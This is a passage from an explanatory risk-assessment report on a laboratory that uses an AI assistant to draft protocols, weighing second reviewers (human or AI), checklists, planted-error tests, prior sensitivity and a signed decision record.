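The five levels are a weak guide. Yang and Park point out that the levels' values never had a documented basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. They estimated dependence from the errors of students operating a simulated nuclear reactor, and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in just one or two of them. The same student also carried out both actions, so two reviewers might depend on each other less, but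 the result gives no reason to assume they are independent.

Hospitals have more experience with second checks, and their results are discouraging. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which checks by two nurses led to 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications, compared with 2.98 for checks by one, a reduction of 29%. If a second reviewer did no better in the laboratory, it would still have 0.06 injuries a year, which is above its limit.

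One reason may be that the second check is rarely independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most cases, the first nurse had told the second what to expect. The review recommends that the second nurse start from the original order and only then look at the first nurse's work. In the laboratory, the second reviewer can work out the hazardous quantities from the protocol's inputs before opening the draft.

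### An AI system as the second reviewer

An AI system would be a cheaper second reviewer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that when an AI system only advises or audits, its errors are largely unrelated to lapses of human attention, so a human and an AI together are safer than either alone, even if the AI is far from perfect. The argument is plausible for lapses caused by tiredness, but less so for errors that nothing in the draft reveals.

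*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides some evidence on how often AI reviewers miss the same errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. If the 11 systems in his ranking had missed errors independently, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all, but seven in 100 did. He had created all seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. A laboratory that uses one model to draft protocols and another to review them should therefore expect both to overlook a missing safety step. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the models he tested date from June 2026 or earlier.

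The amount of checking also matters. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer searched drafts for a single wrong figure. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three look-ups and all of them with nine. A reviewer that recalculates every hazardous quantity should do much better than one that samples a few, and the additional look-ups are almost no extra work for software.

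### Testing the overlap and counting the cost

The laboratory can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted errors. Suppose that each misses six of 30, and that three of these are the same errors. The degree of dependence is then

(3 − 6 × 0.2) / (6 × 0.8) = 37.5%,

which is close to the turning point. But three out of six is a tiny sample, and the true share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. To get 50 misses by the first reviewer instead of six, the laboratory would have to plant about 250 errors. It can spread them over a year or two, and until then it has to decide without knowing the overlap.

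The second reviewer needs to read only the 500 of the 2,000 drafts that involve hazardous quantities. At ten minutes each, this costs about €3,300 a year, which is €48,000 for each injury prevented if the reviewers' misses are independent and €96,000 if they are highly dependent. Reading all 2,000 drafts would cost four times as much and prevent hardly any more injuries. But a hazardous draft can look harmless if the assistant has left out the warning or named the wrong substance, so the laboratory should sort the drafts by the scientist's request and not by the assistant's text.

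A checklist might achieve as much for less. In the study by Nealon and colleagues, the physicists missed 13 of 40 errors without a checklist and five with one, and reported that the reviews took no longer. The same proportional improvement would reduce the laboratory's expected injuries to 0.03 a year and the chance of exceeding the limit to about 7%. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the physicists used the checklist in their second round. When the researchers randomly assigned residents to work with or without a shorter checklist, those with it missed 30% of the errors and those without it missed 47%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With that smaller improvement, the laboratory would still not meet its limit. It decides to use both controls for now.

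### Changing the assumptions

The panel's prior for the error rate is a judgement, so the analyst repeats the calculation with other priors. The table shows the results with one reviewer and no checklist.

| Prior for the error rate | Mean after the tests | Injuries a year | Chance that the rate exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: 1%, weight of 200 drafts | 0.67% | 0.09 | 24% |
| Flat: every rate equally plausible | 0.75% | 0.10 | 27% |
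| Panel: 1%, weight of 2,000 drafts | 0.92% | 0.12 | 35% |
| Pessimist: 5%, weight of 200 drafts | 2.0% | 0.27 | 61% |
| Supplier: 0.1%, weight of 1,000 drafts | 0.21% | 0.03 | 5% |

The assistant fails under every prior except the supplier's. The tests all but rule out the pessimist's prior, which predicts about 20 errors in 400 drafts and gives only a one in 2,000 chance of finding two or fewer. They don't rule out the supplier's figure, which gives an 8% chance of two or more errors. Whether the assistant passes depends on the weight given to that figure. If it counts for 100 drafts instead of 1,000, the mean error rate after the tests is 0.42% and the expected number of injuries almost doubles, to 0.06 a year. Since the laboratory doesn't know what the supplier tested, the lower weight is the safer choice.

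The panel's range for the chance of injury is harder to check and matters more. Panels are often overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. If this range should be 1.5 times as wide on a log scale, it would run from 0.12% to 24%. The median would stay the same, but the mean would rise from 3.1% to 5.7%, and the expected number of injuries from 0.09 to 0.17 a year. Too narrow a range therefore makes the risk look smaller than it is, even if the panel has the median right. One panellist had put the upper end at 25% after seeing a colleague burned by an acid that was ten times too concentrated. The analyst keeps that estimate and the reason for it in the file.

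### The decision record

The one-page record gives the decision and the reasons for it, so that anyone who later disagrees can see which number to dispute.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | AI assistant drafts protocols, about 2,000 a year; a scientist reviews each one |
| Version | Model version and prompt of 1 December 2026 |
| Owner | Laboratory manager |
| Date of decision | 7 December 2026 |
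| Limit | At most a 10% chance of more than 0.1 injuries a year |
| Injury risk now | Mean 0.09 a year, 90% interval 0.005 to 0.3; 24% chance of exceeding the limit |
| Evidence | Error rate: panel and 400 checked drafts. Miss rate: 30 planted errors. Chance of injury: panel only |
| Decision | Keep the assistant, with extra controls for the 500 drafts a year that involve hazardous quantities |
| Controls | A checklist for the first reviewer; a second reviewer who calculates the quantities before seeing the draft |
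| Residual injury risk | 0.02 a year if the reviewers' misses are independent, 0.05 if they overlap heavily; no credit yet for the checklist |
| Spoiled experiments | Six a year (95% interval 2.2 to 13); accepted, except for irreplaceable samples |
| Data leaks | None in 18 months, up to two a year possible; no patients' data or unpublished sequences without a suitable contract |
| Open disagreement | One panellist puts the upper end of the chance of injury at 25%, not 10% |
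| Next steps | Search old records for executed quantity errors by 31 January 2027; plant ten errors a month and give them to both reviewers |
| Reasons to stop early | An injury, or a second reviewer who misses more than half of the first one's misses once there are 20 to judge by |
| Next review | 7 June 2027, or at once if the supplier changes the model |

The entry on residual risk gives two figures because the laboratory doesn't know the overlap, and an average would hide that uncertainty. If the overlap is heavy and the checklist doesn't help, the laboratory would exceed its limit, so the manager is accepting the risk that the controls are too weak. The manager signs for it because the search of old records will be finished within two months. The second reviewer may be unnecessary if the search finds 60 harmless errors, but if it finds a dozen errors and two injuries, the assistant should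 stop drafting hazardous protocols that day.
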